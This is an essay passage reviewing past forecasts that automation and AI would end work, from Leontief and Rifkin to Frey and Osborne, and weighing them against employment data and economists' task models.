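Leontief also tried to measure the threat. Leontief and Duchin (1986), in *The Future Impact of Automation on Workers*, used input-output analysis, the method for which he had won his Nobel Prize. It starts with a table of what each industry buys from every other industry to make one unit of output. Call that table *A*, total output *x*, and final demand (the goods and services that go to consumers, government and other end users) *f*. Then

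*x* = *Ax* + *f*

Total output has to cover both what industries use up and what final buyers want. Multiplying each industry's output by the workers it needs per unit, then adding the results, gives total employment. Automation leads firms to buy more computers and use fewer workers per unit of output. The method therefore includes the jobs created in making computers as well as the jobs that computers replace.

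The reference scenario assumed no further automation after 1980. The other scenarios assumed that computers, robots and electronic office equipment would spread, either slowly or quickly. In the fast scenario, the economy of 2000 needed over 20 million (11.7 percent) fewer workers than in the reference scenario. Clerical workers fell from about 18 percent of employment in 1978 to about 11 percent in 2000, while professionals rose from about 16 to 20 percent.

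Most of the 20 million "saved" workers would never have existed, so the figure was not a forecast of job losses. If 20 million was 11.7 percent of the reference workforce, that workforce must have exceeded 170 million, but only about 143 million Americans had jobs or were looking for one in 2000. Leontief and Duchin concluded that automation would not cause dramatic unemployment by 2000 if the transition went smoothly, which is much milder than what Leontief wrote in his essays.

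Even for a given amount of automation, the estimate of labor saved was probably too high. Ayres, Brautzsch and Mori (1987), in *Computer Integrated Manufacturing and Employment*, pointed out that Leontief and Duchin set most of final demand outside the model, so lower costs could not lead people to buy more. Suppose a workshop sells 1,000 desks a year and spends ten hours on each, and new machines cut the time to eight hours. If sales stay at 1,000, as the model would assume, the workshop needs 8,000 hours of labor instead of 10,000. But if a lower price raises sales to 1,300, it needs 10,400 hours, more than before.

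Ayres and his colleagues also noted that the tables dated from 1967, 1972 and 1977, and that an industry's "average" technology is a poor guide to unusually large innovations. Still, the study got the direction of occupational change right. Professional and technical workers made up almost 19 percent of American employment in 2000, close to the share projected in the fast scenario. Clerical workers made up about 14 percent, a slower decline than projected, though changes in the official categories make the comparison rough.

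### Nilsson's warning about AI

Nils Nilsson, a pioneer of robotics and artificial intelligence at the research institute SRI, thought economists were underestimating AI. In *Artificial Intelligence, Employment, and Income*, Nilsson (1984) described the prevailing view that AI, like earlier technologies, would raise productivity, expand the economy and change the mix of jobs without reducing their number. He called this view too conservative because the new machines could perform tasks requiring reasoning, judgment and perception, and so could also fill many of the new jobs that an expanding economy creates.

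Herbert Simon was as optimistic about AI as Nilsson, but he expected comparative advantage to keep people employed. Robert Solow had a different reason for doubt, remarking in 1987 that the computer age was visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. If computers had been replacing labor on a large scale, output per hour should have been rising quickly, and it was not.

Solow's point was a good answer to anyone who thought the end of work had already begun, but it did not refute Nilsson, who was writing about machines that did not yet exist. The commercial AI of the 1980s worked only in narrow fields, and investors had lost interest in it by the end of the decade. The employment figures of the next thirty years are therefore little evidence of whether he was right.

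### Rifkin's forecast

Jeremy Rifkin took the argument to a much larger audience with *The End of Work* (1995), which predicted a "steady and inevitable decline of jobs" in manufacturing, retail, finance, transport, farming and government. Leontief and Robert Heilbroner praised the book. In a Mother Jones article, *Will there be a job for me in the new Information Age?*, Rifkin wrote that as many as 90 million of America's 124 million jobs were potentially vulnerable to automation. He listed factory workers, secretaries, salesclerks, bank tellers, telephone operators, librarians and middle managers among those "destined for virtual extinction".

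He expected farming to change just as much. In an interview with Khor (1994), in *Worldwide Unemployment Crisis, Warns Expert*, he said that laboratories would use tissue culture and genetic engineering to grow substitutes for outdoor crops, which would threaten the livelihoods of farmers across poorer countries.

Rifkin knew that workers displaced by earlier mechanization had found new jobs, moving from farms to factories and then to offices. He argued that this would stop because computers were now reaching all three at once. In his view, only the "knowledge sector" of engineers, programmers, scientists and consultants was growing, and it needed just a small elite. In *Jeremy Rifkin*, an interview from about the end of 1996, he told Harris that thousands of workers would never stream out of a factory gate at Microsoft. An essay in Education Week (1996) likewise said that such professionals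 would never be needed in "mass" numbers.

Laura Tyson, an economic adviser to President Clinton, raised the usual objection after debating Rifkin on television. She argued that the car had destroyed jobs in the buggy trade but created more on the assembly line, and that new technologies would bring products nobody could yet imagine. Rifkin called the argument compelling but thought it might be wrong, because nearly workerless factories would make the new products too.

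Rifkin expected firms to suffer as well, because people without wages would buy less, as the Triple Revolution memorandum had argued in 1964. He added that pension funds, then worth more than $5 trillion, financed much of American investment. If employers replaced permanent staff with machines and temporary workers, contributions would dwindle and companies would lose a major source of capital.

As a remedy, Rifkin wanted employers to share productivity gains through higher pay and shorter hours, usually a thirty-hour week. He also wanted people to find work in the "third sector" of charities, churches, clubs and community groups. Governments would pay volunteers and unemployed people for this work, partly from a tax on consumption and cuts in defense spending.

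The sociologists Stanley Aronowitz and William DiFazio published a similar forecast, *The Jobless Future*, in 1994. Compa (1995) reviewed it alongside Rifkin's book in *A World Without Work?* and found it gloomier. Rifkin thought the top 20 percent of workers would prosper, while Aronowitz and DiFazio expected computers and cost-cutting managers to push down many of those professionals too. They also wanted a thirty-hour week without a pay cut, but preferred to finance public programs through a more progressive income tax.

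### Replies from economists and the left

The economist Paul Krugman attacked this reasoning in *The Accidental Theorist*, a 1997 essay aimed at the journalist William Greider. Like Rifkin, Greider had inferred job losses overall from job losses in particular industries. Krugman imagined an economy with 120 million workers who make only hot dogs and buns, which people always eat together. One worker takes two days to make either a hot dog or a bun. With 60 million workers on each product, the economy produces 30 million of each a day.

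Then a new method lets a worker make a sausage in one day. A complete hot dog now takes three days of labor instead of four, so the same 120 million people can make 40 million of them, with 40 million workers making sausages and 80 million making buns. A reporter who visited only the sausage factories would find that output had risen by a third while a third of the jobs had disappeared. The reporter might conclude that work was ending, even though the 20 million people who had left the sausage factories would be baking buns.

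The example shows that job losses in one industry do not add up to job losses in the whole economy. But it assumes that people spend their extra income and that displaced sausage makers can become bakers. Rifkin claimed that the industries expected to hire displaced workers were automating too and would not need them. Sandwichman (2015), an economics blogger, complained that Krugman never withdrew his charge against Greider, even after expressing some sympathy for the Luddites.

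A reply to Rifkin on the economics website Econlib (2005) argued that the end of "mass labor" would mean more service jobs, not long lines of unemployed people. It also compared the market with housework, arguing that vacuum cleaners and dishwashers had freed people from chores, while a government that rationed paid work by limiting hours would lower people's earnings and push them back into doing more chores.

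The philosopher George Caffentzis attacked Rifkin from the left in "The End of Work or the Renaissance of Slavery?" (Common Sense, 1999). He started from Marx's theory that profit comes from workers' unpaid labor. He reasoned that each time a machine permanently replaces a worker, the total profit available to capitalists as a class falls, a step quoted in the blog post *"End of work" literature; "counteracting causes"* (2010). If machines replaced most workers, little profit would be left, and capitalism would be in danger long before it could pay for a peaceful third sector. Caffentzis expected capitalists to avoid this by drawing more people into low-paid, labor-intensive work elsewhere in the world.

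Few economists accept that theory of profit, and a firm with no workers can make money if people buy its goods. But his prediction about where labor would go was more accurate than Rifkin's, as the growth of garment factories in Asia shows.

Other critics focused on the third sector. In *What is Wrong with this Picture?* (1995), the anarchist writer Bob Black asked why automation would spare it, though he otherwise thought Rifkin might be right about the future of work. Rifkin argued that looking after thirty small children is harder to automate than much of what lawyers and architects do. Compa objected that most people would not willingly give up income for satisfying but poorly paid community work. He saw a "shared genteel poverty" in both books and thought unions should keep fighting over wages, hours and security.

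### Rifkin's dates

Several of Rifkin's claims had deadlines, most of them in the interview with Harris, and all the deadlines have passed:

| Claim | Due | What happened | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| The American economy would probably crash into a deep recession | By the 1996 election | It grew until March 2001 | Wrong |
| Most jobs in offices, banks, libraries, wholesale and retail would probably be gone | About 2001 | Retail employment rose from about 14 million to 15 million | Wrong |
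| Machines would undercut the cheapest workers in poor countries | About 2001 | Bangladesh went from about 1.3 million garment workers in the mid-1990s to about 4 million by 2019 | Wrong |
| Only 12 percent of American workers would be on the factory floor (Peter Drucker's estimate) | About 2006 | Manufacturing had about 10 percent of payroll jobs | Right |
| Less than 2 percent of the world's workforce would be on traditional assembly lines, and the factory worker would have virtually disappeared | 2020 | Manufacturing employed more than a tenth of the world's workers | Wrong |
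| As little as 2 percent of the labor force could produce all the goods the world demands | 2025 | Farming and industry still employed about half the world's workers | Wrong in practice |

Farms, mines, factories and building sites still employ roughly one in seven workers in the United States. The claim about producing all the world's goods concerned how many workers the world would need, not how many it would employ, so a defender could say that the world employs far more than necessary. That is hard to believe of the United States, where firms have strong reasons to cut costs.

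A few of the occupations on Rifkin's list, including telephone operators, did nearly disappear, but later than he expected. Bank tellers have declined in number, but the United States still had about 350,000 of them in 2023, down from more than half a million in 2013.

### Employment since 1995

The broader forecast of a shrinking need for labor had no firm date. Official American figures give little support for it:

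| United States | 1995 | 2000 | 2007 | 2019 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People employed | 125m | 137m | 146m | 158m | about 163m |
| Unemployment rate | 5.6% | 4.0% | 4.6% | 3.7% | about 4.3% |
| Unemployment, broad measure | 10.1% | 7.0% | 8.3% | 7.2% | about 8% |
| People over 15 working or seeking work | 67% | 67% | 66% | 63% | 62% |
| Weekly hours, private nonsupervisory jobs | 34.3 | 34.3 | 33.8 | 33.6 | 33.7 |
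| Manufacturing jobs | 17.2m | 17.3m | 13.9m | 12.8m | about 12.7m |
| Men aged 25–54 working or seeking work | 92% | 92% | 91% | 89% | 89% |

Rifkin said official unemployment hid people who had given up looking and people stuck in part-time or temporary jobs. He put the real rate at 13.5 percent in 1996. The broad measure in the table also counts part-time workers who want full-time jobs and people who recently stopped looking. It was under 10 percent in 1996 and has been lower in most years since, with exceptions during the long slump after 2008 and the first months of the pandemic.

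Labor force participation has fallen by about five percentage points since 2000, but much of that reflects an aging population. Among people aged 25 to 54, about 80 percent had jobs in 2025, compared with 81.5 percent in 2000. Rifkin had recommended shortening hours to share the same work among more people, but hours hardly changed, so work-sharing does not explain why employment stayed high.

The International Labour Organization (ILO) estimates that about 2.6 billion people worldwide had jobs in 2000, 3 billion in 2007, 3.3 billion in 2019 and 3.6 billion in 2025. Unemployment fell from around 6 percent to 5 percent over the same period. *Record 180 million unemployed worldwide, UN labour agency reports* (UN News, 2003) covered the ILO's warning that the number of unemployed people had risen by 20 million in two years. That number is about the same today, in a much larger workforce. The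 share of adults working or seeking work fell from about 65 to 61 percent, partly because more young people stay in school and populations are older. Average hours remained long, at about 44 a week in 2019.

These totals include many people in poor countries who cannot afford to be unemployed and survive on whatever informal work they can find. The totals are evidence that people were still working, but not that the work paid well. HumanProgress' *The changing nature of work* reports that farming's share of world employment did shrink, from 44 percent in 1991 to 28 percent in 2018. But most of the people who left farming moved to towns for other work, and laboratory-grown crops had almost nothing to do with the decline.

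Rifkin was right that high technology would employ relatively few people. Tsafos calculates that the American information industry, which includes software, telecommunications and publishing, added a net total of only 84,000 jobs after 1990, because losses at newspapers and telephone companies offset most of the gains in software. Computer and mathematical occupations now account for about one American job in thirty. Tyson was wrong if she expected the makers of new products to do most of the hiring. But Rifkin wrongly assumed that no other employers would do it, when health care, education, professional services, restaurants and hotels provided most of the new jobs.

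The nonprofit sector grew too, but it did not become a refuge for people no longer needed in the market economy. strategy+business' *The End of Work Revisited* reports that nonprofits added jobs between 2007 and 2009 while the rest of the private sector cut them. But nonprofits account for only about a tenth of US private employment, and many of their workers are in hospitals and universities that charge for their services.

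The timing also counts against Rifkin's mechanism. American productivity grew by nearly 3 percent a year between 1995 and 2004, about twice the rate of the previous two decades, and unemployment fell to 4 percent during the first half of that boom. Productivity growth then slowed, and Krugman has called the early end of the computer-driven boom disappointing. Unemployment was highest after the 2008 financial crisis, when banks had failed and customers had cut their spending.

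### Factories, men and imports

Manufacturing did decline, from 38 percent of American nonfarm jobs in 1945 to 15 percent in 1996, according to Meisenheimer (1998) in *The services industry in the 'good' versus 'bad' jobs debate*. It is now about 8 percent. For decades its share had fallen mainly because other industries grew faster, but between 2000 and 2010 the number of factory jobs dropped by almost 6 million.

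Rifkin underestimated trade when he told Khor that moving production to poorer countries was a minor cause of job losses compared with technology. Daron Acemoglu, David Autor and three colleagues (2016) estimated that the United States lost between 2 and 2.4 million jobs to competition from Chinese imports from 1999 to 2011, about a million of them in manufacturing. Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo (2020) put the jobs lost to industrial robots between 1990 and 2007 at no more than about 400,000.

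Robots are only one kind of automation, so these numbers don't show how much of the decline came from technology. Imports from China account for less than a fifth of the lost factory jobs, and recessions account for some of the rest. Rising productivity is the usual explanation for the remainder, but Susan Houseman (2018) showed that the computer industry produced much of the measured growth in manufacturing output, because statisticians count a faster chip as more output. Output grew slowly in most other factories, so weak sales and foreign competition may have eliminated more jobs than the headline productivity figures suggest.

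Rifkin called the men who had given up looking for work "the missing men". Labor force participation among men aged 25 to 54 fell by about two and a half percentage points between 1995 and 2019, equivalent to about 1.5 million men. Katharine Abraham and Melissa Kearney (2020) studied the fall in employment among all adults after 1999 and attributed more of it to Chinese imports than to any other cause they could measure, with robots second. The loss was serious, especially in factory towns, but it was a small fraction of the 90 million jobs that Rifkin had called vulnerable. Men's participation had also started falling in the 1950s, long before the microchip.

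### Frey and Osborne's 47 percent

In 2013 Carl Benedikt Frey and Michael Osborne of Oxford University published *The Future of Employment*, which estimated that 47 percent of American jobs were at high risk of computerization. They started with 702 occupations in a government database that describes what each job involves. With a group of machine-learning researchers, they marked 70 of them as either fully automatable or not. They then trained a statistical model to predict those judgments from nine features of each occupation, including finger dexterity, originality, persuasion and caring for others. The model gave every occupation a probability of computerization, and they counted those above 70 percent as high risk.

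Frey and Osborne's estimate concerned what computers could become technically capable of doing, "perhaps" within a decade or two. They said they did not try to estimate how many jobs would disappear, which would also depend on wages, the price of machines, regulation and public resistance, and they did not count new jobs. Many newspapers nevertheless reported that robots would take nearly half of all jobs by the early 2030s. Thirteen years later, it is still too early to judge the technical claim, since its time range runs to 2033, and employment figures alone would not show whether it was right.

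Melanie Arntz, Terry Gregory and Ulrich Zierahn (2016) questioned Frey and Osborne's decision to rate whole occupations. They used a survey that asked individual workers about their tasks, and found that only 9 percent of American jobs were at high risk of automation. Frey and Osborne had given bookkeeping clerks a 98 percent probability of automation, for example, but about three-quarters of these clerks worked in teams or face to face with other people. Ljubica Nedelkoska and Glenda Quintini (2018) estimated that 14 percent of jobs across 32 countries were at high risk, and expected another 32 percent to change substantially.

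Part of the gap between 47 and 9 percent comes from the cutoff for high risk. If ten bookkeepers each have a 72 percent risk, all ten count as high-risk. If five have a 60 percent risk and five have an 84 percent risk, only five count, though the average is the same. The smaller estimates better describe how jobs differ, but they also rely on Frey and Osborne's judgments about what machines can do. Those judgments included originality and persuasion as obstacles to automation, and language models have since become good at both.

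Alexandre Georgieff and Anna Milanez (2021) studied employment in 21 countries between 2012 and 2019, using Nedelkoska and Quintini's measure of automation risk. Employment grew in every country, but by only 6 percent in high-risk occupations, compared with 18 percent in low-risk ones. The risk ranking therefore gave some indication of which occupations would grow more slowly, even though most high-risk occupations did not shrink.

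Some American occupations that Frey and Osborne rated as high-risk shrank over the following decade, while others grew. Telemarketing jobs fell by more than half. The number of heavy-truck drivers rose from about 1.6 million to 2 million, and the number of accountants and auditors from about 1.1 million to 1.4 million. In *2020 Final Report*, written for an MIT task force, Autor, Mindell and Reynolds (2020) wrote that robotics and autonomous vehicles had advanced remarkably, but firms had repeatedly postponed their deadlines and automation had not upended the labor market.

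In a 2022 audit for the US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), Michael Handel examined occupations often described as threatened by AI and robots, such as radiologists and translators, and compared their recent growth with earlier trends and official projections. He found little evidence that job losses were accelerating or that growth had departed from past trends. He could measure whether an occupation grew, but not how many jobs it would have gained without the new machines. According to a report prepared for the BLS, no statistical agency anywhere had a comprehensive way of collecting the data needed to estimate this. Handel also published his audit in July 2022, four months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

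## Why did employment survive earlier waves of automation?

Most of the failed forecasts counted the jobs machines would take over and assumed that little would replace them. In 1891 the British economist David Schloss mocked this reasoning as the "theory of the Lump of Labour", the belief that there is a fixed amount of work to do. Economists since then have usually replied that higher productivity makes people richer, so they buy more, and somebody has to produce what they buy.

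Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* that this answer is incomplete. Demand for labor keeps pace with production only if the labor share stays constant. If machines also produce the extra goods, most of the extra spending goes to the machines' owners, which is close to what Rifkin told Tyson. A full explanation must include why producing more kept requiring people.

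### Tasks, machines and wages

The economists Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence, Automation and Work*, use a *task model*, in which output comes from many tasks, such as welding a joint or checking an invoice, and either people or machines do each one. Imagine the tasks in a line, with those best suited to machines on the left. Machines do every task up to a point *I*, and people do the rest, up to the newest task, *N*. The line always has a length of 1, because each new task makes an old one obsolete. In the simplest version, every task receives an equal share of spending, so the labor share *s* is just the length of the people's part:

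*s* = *N* − *I*

If *Y* is total output and *L* is the number of workers, the average wage is

*W* = *s* × *Y*/*L*

Automation moves *I* to the right. People then do fewer tasks, so *s* falls, which lowers the wage (the displacement effect). But firms automate a task only when a machine does it more cheaply, so output per worker rises, which raises the wage (the productivity effect). Inventing new tasks moves *N* to the right. If people do the new tasks, *s* rises again (the reinstatement effect).

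The size of the savings determines whether automation alone raises wages. Suppose machines take over a fraction *a* of all tasks, and that workers had cost *c* times as much as machines in those tasks, on average. With the number of workers and machines fixed,

new wage / old wage = ((*s* − *a*) / *s*) × *c*^*a*

Automation's effect on employment has two parts, displacement and productivity. In an invented economy with 100 tasks, machines take over ten of them at a twelfth of what workers cost. Later, ten new tasks appear that people do, and these raise output by another 5 percent.

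| | Start | After automation | After new tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks people do | 60 | 50 | 60 |
| Labor share | 60% | 50% | 60% |
| Output per worker | $50,000 | $64,000 | $67,200 |
| Average wage | $30,000 | $32,000 | $40,320 |

Automation raised the wage slightly even though labor's share of income fell. The new tasks then restored that share and raised the wage much more.

If the machines are instead only 20 percent cheaper than the workers they replace, the labor share still falls to 50 percent, but output per worker rises only to about $51,100. The average wage therefore drops 15 percent, to about $25,600. To keep it at $30,000, the machines would have to do the ten tasks for about a sixth of what workers cost. Automation is thus worse for wages when it saves little money. Acemoglu and Restrepo call such inventions "so-so technologies" and give automated customer service as an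 example.

Wages can recover without any new tasks if firms go on to build more machines, which keeps output per worker growing. Allen explains the end of Engels' pause in a similar way, but in his model the labor share also recovers.

Leontief's horses also did many tasks before the tractor, and reinstatement did not save them. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2015), in *The Race between Machine and Man*, reply that people, unlike horses, have a comparative advantage in new, complex tasks. They also describe a self-correcting process in which automation makes labor cheaper relative to machines, so inventors can profit more from creating tasks for people, and the labor share eventually returns to its old level.

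However, the human advantage in new tasks is an assumption of the model, not a result. If automation becomes permanently easier to invent, the economy in the model can settle at a lower labor share. The two economists suggested in 2015 that a long period of rapid automation might be followed by one that favored labor. They presented this only as a theoretical possibility and gave no date, but ten years later the American labor share had fallen further.

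### Labor demand before and after 1987

Acemoglu and Restrepo (2019), in *Automation and New Tasks*, used the model to explain the growth of American labor demand, which they measured as total real pay per person in the population. They estimated how much of the change in each industry's labor share could not be explained by changes in wages and the cost of capital, then counted unexplained falls as displacement and unexplained rises as reinstatement.

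| Percent a year | 1947–87 | 1987–2017 |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | +2.4 | +1.54 |
| Displacement | −0.48 | −0.70 |
| Reinstatement | +0.47 | +0.35 |
| Growth of real pay per head | 2.5 | 1.33 |

(Smaller effects, such as shifts between industries, account for the rest.)

In the decades before 1987, including during the automation scare of the 1960s, machines displaced workers at a substantial rate, but new tasks offset almost all of the loss. After 1987, displacement sped up and the creation of new tasks slowed, which reduced labor demand by about 10 percent over thirty years, though employment still grew. The imbalance affected pay more than jobs, and slower productivity growth hurt pay even more.

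The calculation may count other changes as displacement, since an industry's labor share can also fall because firms raise their prices further above their costs or move labor-intensive work abroad. If an industry automates some tasks and creates others in the same few years, the calculation shows only the difference, so the true figures for both are probably larger. The table is better evidence that the balance moved against labor than of exactly how much automation took place.

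### Work that did not exist in 1940

US census records give more direct evidence of new tasks. The Census Bureau keeps an index of tens of thousands of job titles, which its clerks use to classify the jobs people write on their forms. When enough people give a title that fits nothing in the index, the bureau adds it. It had added "airplane designer" by 1950, "mental-health counselor" by 1970 and "wind turbine technician" by 2010.

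In *New Frontiers*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2024) compared successive editions of the Census Bureau's index of occupations and estimated that about 60 percent of Americans employed in 2018 had job titles added since 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers. The bureau doesn't publish the number of people with each title, so the economists assumed that workers in each occupation were spread evenly across its titles. If 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, they counted 5 percent of its workers as doing new work.

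The same team later gained access to people's actual answers, and the 2026 paper reports that 18.3 percent of workers in 2011–2023 had titles introduced since 1970. The older method would have given about one in three. The 60 percent figure is therefore probably too high, though perhaps by a smaller proportion, since older titles have had more time to attract workers. Some new titles also describe old work. The index added "sommelier" only in 2010, but restaurants had employed people to choose wine long before. Even with these corrections, the variety of paid work has grown, whereas forecasters of the end of work expected machines to push people into fewer and fewer occupations.

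Automation doesn't seem to create this work by itself. For the 2024 paper, Autor and colleagues compared the text of American patents since 1920 with descriptions of occupations. They classed patents as augmentation if they resembled what an occupation produces, such as a method of strengthening fingernails in the case of nail technicians. They classed patents as automation if they resembled the tasks workers perform, such as a mail-sorting machine. New titles appeared in occupations with many augmentation patents, and employment there grew. Automation patents didn't predict new titles, and employment fell after them. To check whether invention was causing the changes, the economists used breakthroughs from two decades earlier to predict later patents, and got similar results.

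Automation and augmentation have tended to affect the same occupations at the same time, which may be why people often credit automation with the new jobs. But these findings don't guarantee that one will accompany the other. The researchers also found signs that automation has reduced labor demand more strongly since 1980, while augmentation has not become more helpful, though they caution that their measures are too rough to settle this.

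Displaced workers often don't get the new jobs. Autor and colleagues found that people in new work are younger and better educated than others in the same occupation, and that the newest job titles pay the most. The skills needed for new work spread slowly. Tarek Hassan, Aakash Kalyani and Pascual Restrepo found that 57 percent of the jobs linked to a technology require a college degree when the technology first appears, and 34 percent do eighty years later, in research described in NBER's *New Work, New Technologies, and the Skill Premium* (2026).

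Between 1920 and 1940 AT&T introduced mechanical switching city by city, and the number of telephone operators in each city fell by 50 to 80 percent. James Feigenbaum and Daniel Gross (2024) found that young women who came of age afterward were just as likely to have jobs, because offices and restaurants hired them instead. Women who were already operators were less likely to be working ten years later, and those who were working were often in lower-paid occupations.

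### When cheaper goods create jobs

An industry can automate and still add workers if lower prices bring in enough customers. In *Artificial Intelligence and Jobs*, Bessen (2019) studied the US cotton textile, steel and car industries over periods of up to two centuries. In all three, employment grew for decades while productivity rose quickly. Employment declined only later.

The explanation depends on the *price elasticity of demand*, the percentage by which sales rise when the price falls by 1 percent. If a competitive industry passes its savings on to customers, then approximately

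growth of employment = (elasticity − 1) × growth of productivity

Employment therefore rises with productivity when the elasticity is above one, and falls when it is below one. Bessen's rough estimates start far above one and end near zero:

| | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton cloth | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Cars | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

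By these figures, a 10 percent rise in productivity would have increased employment in cotton textiles by about 11 percent in 1810 and reduced it by about 10 percent in 1995.

Bessen thinks demand changed because people buy cloth for different purposes. When cloth is expensive, a family buys only the clothes it needs most. As cloth gets cheaper, the family buys spare clothes and then curtains. Once it has all the curtains it wants, a further price cut sells very little more cloth. American makers of woven cotton and synthetic cloth employed more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. In steel, the number fell from over 500,000 to about 100,000. Imports took some of these jobs, especially in later years, but Bessen attributes most of the decline to technology and satisfied demand.

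His model matches the employment figures closely, but he estimated its demand curves from the same history, so the match is only weak evidence for it. The basic pattern does not depend on the model. During the nineteenth century, output per hour in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold and consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so the industry needed more than three times as many hours of labor.

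This growth helped the industry's workforce as a whole, but not every worker in it. Britain's handloom weavers lost their livelihoods while sales of cotton cloth were booming, because power looms met the extra demand. Once customers have as much of a product as they want, the industry's former workers depend on demand for other products, as Krugman's sausage makers did when they took up baking.

### What robots did to local jobs

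Industrial robots make it possible to study the effects of displacement over a short period. *Robots and Jobs* (Acemoglu and Restrepo, 2020) compared American commuting zones, which are areas where most people both live and work. It estimated each zone's exposure to robots from how fast different industries had adopted them and how many local people those industries employed, so a zone with many car factories had high exposure. The most exposed zones had not followed different trends from other zones before 1990, which makes it less likely that an older decline explains the results.

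According to MIT Sloan's figures for 722 zones, the number of robots rose by about one per thousand workers between 1990 and 2007. In the average zone, this lowered the share of people with jobs by 0.39 percentage points and wages by 0.77 percent, compared with a zone that had no exposure to robots. Each robot eliminated about six local jobs. Robohub's *How many jobs do robots really replace* puts the national loss at about 3.3 jobs per robot, which is smaller because cheaper goods also benefit places without robots. The national figure is less certain because comparing zones shows only how they differ, and economists need a model to estimate an effect that all zones share.

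Studies of other countries have found less harm to employment. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels (2018) examined 17 rich countries between 1993 and 2007. They found that robots raised productivity and had no clear effect on total employment, although less-skilled workers did a smaller share of the work. Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues (2021) compared local areas in Germany, much as Acemoglu and Restrepo had in the United States. Robots reduced manufacturing employment there, but services added about as many jobs, and many factory workers stayed with their employers in new roles.

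Michael Koch, Ilya Manuylov and Marcel Smolka (2021) found that Spanish manufacturers employed more people after adopting robots. Total employment could still have fallen, because these firms grew partly at the expense of competitors without robots. In a literature survey for NBER, Restrepo concludes that the displacement effect has wide support. He helped develop the theory, but the German results also support his conclusion for manufacturing. The studies differ mainly on whether other employers make up for the loss, and the answer may differ between countries.

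### How far comparative advantage protects wages

Herbert Simon's argument that comparative advantage keeps people employed depends on machines being scarce, and so does those people's pay. Suppose that in an hour a machine can either design one circuit or give four haircuts, while a barber can give one haircut and cannot design circuits. If a circuit design sells for $60 and there are too few machines to meet the demand, an hour of machine time is worth $60. A haircut by machine then costs $15, so the barber can earn up to $15 an hour.

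If the number of machines grows until an hour of their time rents for $20, the barber's limit falls to $5. The barber could still be better off if other prices fell enough for $5 to buy more than $15 once did. But food and housing also need land and energy, which more machines would not necessarily make cheap. In a footnote, Autor and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which wages fall to the rental cost of equivalent machines, which may not be enough to live on.

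### Shorter hours

People have also taken part of the gain from machines as free time. Annual hours per worker in the West roughly halved between 1870 and 1998. That would have doubled the number of jobs only if the amount of work were fixed, the mistaken assumption that Schloss mocked. Shorter hours probably eased some of the adjustment before the Second World War. They explain much less of the growth in US employment since 1995, because weekly hours have barely changed over that period.

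People still work far more than the fifteen hours a week that Keynes suggested for 2030. Acemoglu and Restrepo say he wrongly predicted widespread technological unemployment. That description is unfair, because he thought the lasting problem would be how people used their leisure.

Living standards in Britain and the United States have risen as much as Keynes predicted, but his forecast of a fifteen-hour working week has not come true and almost certainly won't. American workers average roughly 1,800 hours a year, or 35 a week with holidays included. Germans average about 1,340, or 26 a week. Spreading the work over all adults, including students and retired people, still gives about 20 hours a week in the United States, and that average is lowered by retirement, whereas Keynes was describing a short working week.

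He seems to have underestimated how much people would want to buy. He also paid too little attention to the price of leisure. Someone whose hourly pay doubles can work half as long for the same income, but each hour off then means giving up twice as much pay. Germany and the United States have much the same technology, so the gap in their working hours suggests that unions, taxes and laws matter too.

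### The conditions

Each mechanism has failed somewhere when its conditions were missing:

| Mechanism | What it needs | Where it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Productivity effect | Large savings, and enough total spending to buy the extra output | The Great Depression, when spending collapsed |
| Reinstatement | New tasks that people can do more cheaply than machines | Farm horses, which had no new tasks to move to |
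| Demand within an industry | Customers who buy much more when prices fall | American steel in the late twentieth century |
| Comparative advantage | Machine time that stays scarce and expensive | Handloom weavers, as power looms multiplied |
| Shorter hours | Workers who want more free time and can bargain for it | American factories after the mid-1940s |

Government policy can help raise total spending, as it did in the 1960s. But extra spending, reinstatement (the creation of new tasks for workers) and demand within an industry can support employment only if people can still do some valuable tasks more cheaply than machines, at a wage they can live on.

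Earlier machines usually did only part of a job, and people did the rest. Of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, Bessen found only one, elevator operator, that had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. He limited his argument about AI to the following ten or twenty years, because demand for a service no longer creates jobs once machines can provide it without people. We can't tell from the history of partial automation whether AI will reach that point.

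Employment has consistently survived automation, but no economic law requires people to invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones. In the United States, the two rates were almost equal for forty years after 1947, but over the next thirty years machines took over old tasks twice as fast as people created new ones.

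## What can a run of failed forecasts show about the next one?

In an interview clip that circulated in November 2026, Tao Lin, who works on the safeguards team at the AI company Anthropic, predicted that nearly everyone would become permanently unemployable. Lin thought AI might match the best human experts in almost every field by around the end of 2027. The pseudonymous newsletter writer Polemic Paine (2026) replied in *AI and the Fear of Mass Unemployment*, "We have heard this before." Paine wrote that the Luddites smashed knitting frames and Keynes worried about technological unemployment, yet each time people found something else to do. Keynes is a poor example, since he expected the problem to pass, but the argument does not depend on him. It holds that because people have repeatedly predicted the end of work and it has never come, the latest prediction is probably wrong too.

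The argument is stronger when it also explains why the forecasts fail. People can list the jobs that a new machine threatens because those jobs already exist, but they can't list the jobs that will replace them. Paine imagines asking a laborer digging Britain's railway cuttings in the 1830s how trains would change employment. The man might have worried about the coaching inns, but he could not have foreseen package holidays or commuter suburbs. People who build AI may be equally unable to foresee new kinds of work, in which case they will overestimate job losses even if they are right about what the machines can do.

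The economist Noah Smith makes a more careful case in *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (2026), relying on Acemoglu and Restrepo's task model rather than on a list of failures. He points out that software engineers now write less code themselves but spend more time deciding what code to ask for, checking it and fitting it into products. Those are new tasks, and he argues that AI might be creating many more of them. This case is more useful than a list of failed forecasts because critics can test it by looking at what AI does, while the list would be just as long whatever AI could do.

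### The outside view

*Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts* (1993), by Daniel Kahneman and Dan Lovallo, gives the general reason for consulting past cases. People tend to treat each problem as unique and take an *inside view*, predicting from their own plans and scenarios and neglecting past statistics. An *outside view* starts with how similar cases turned out.

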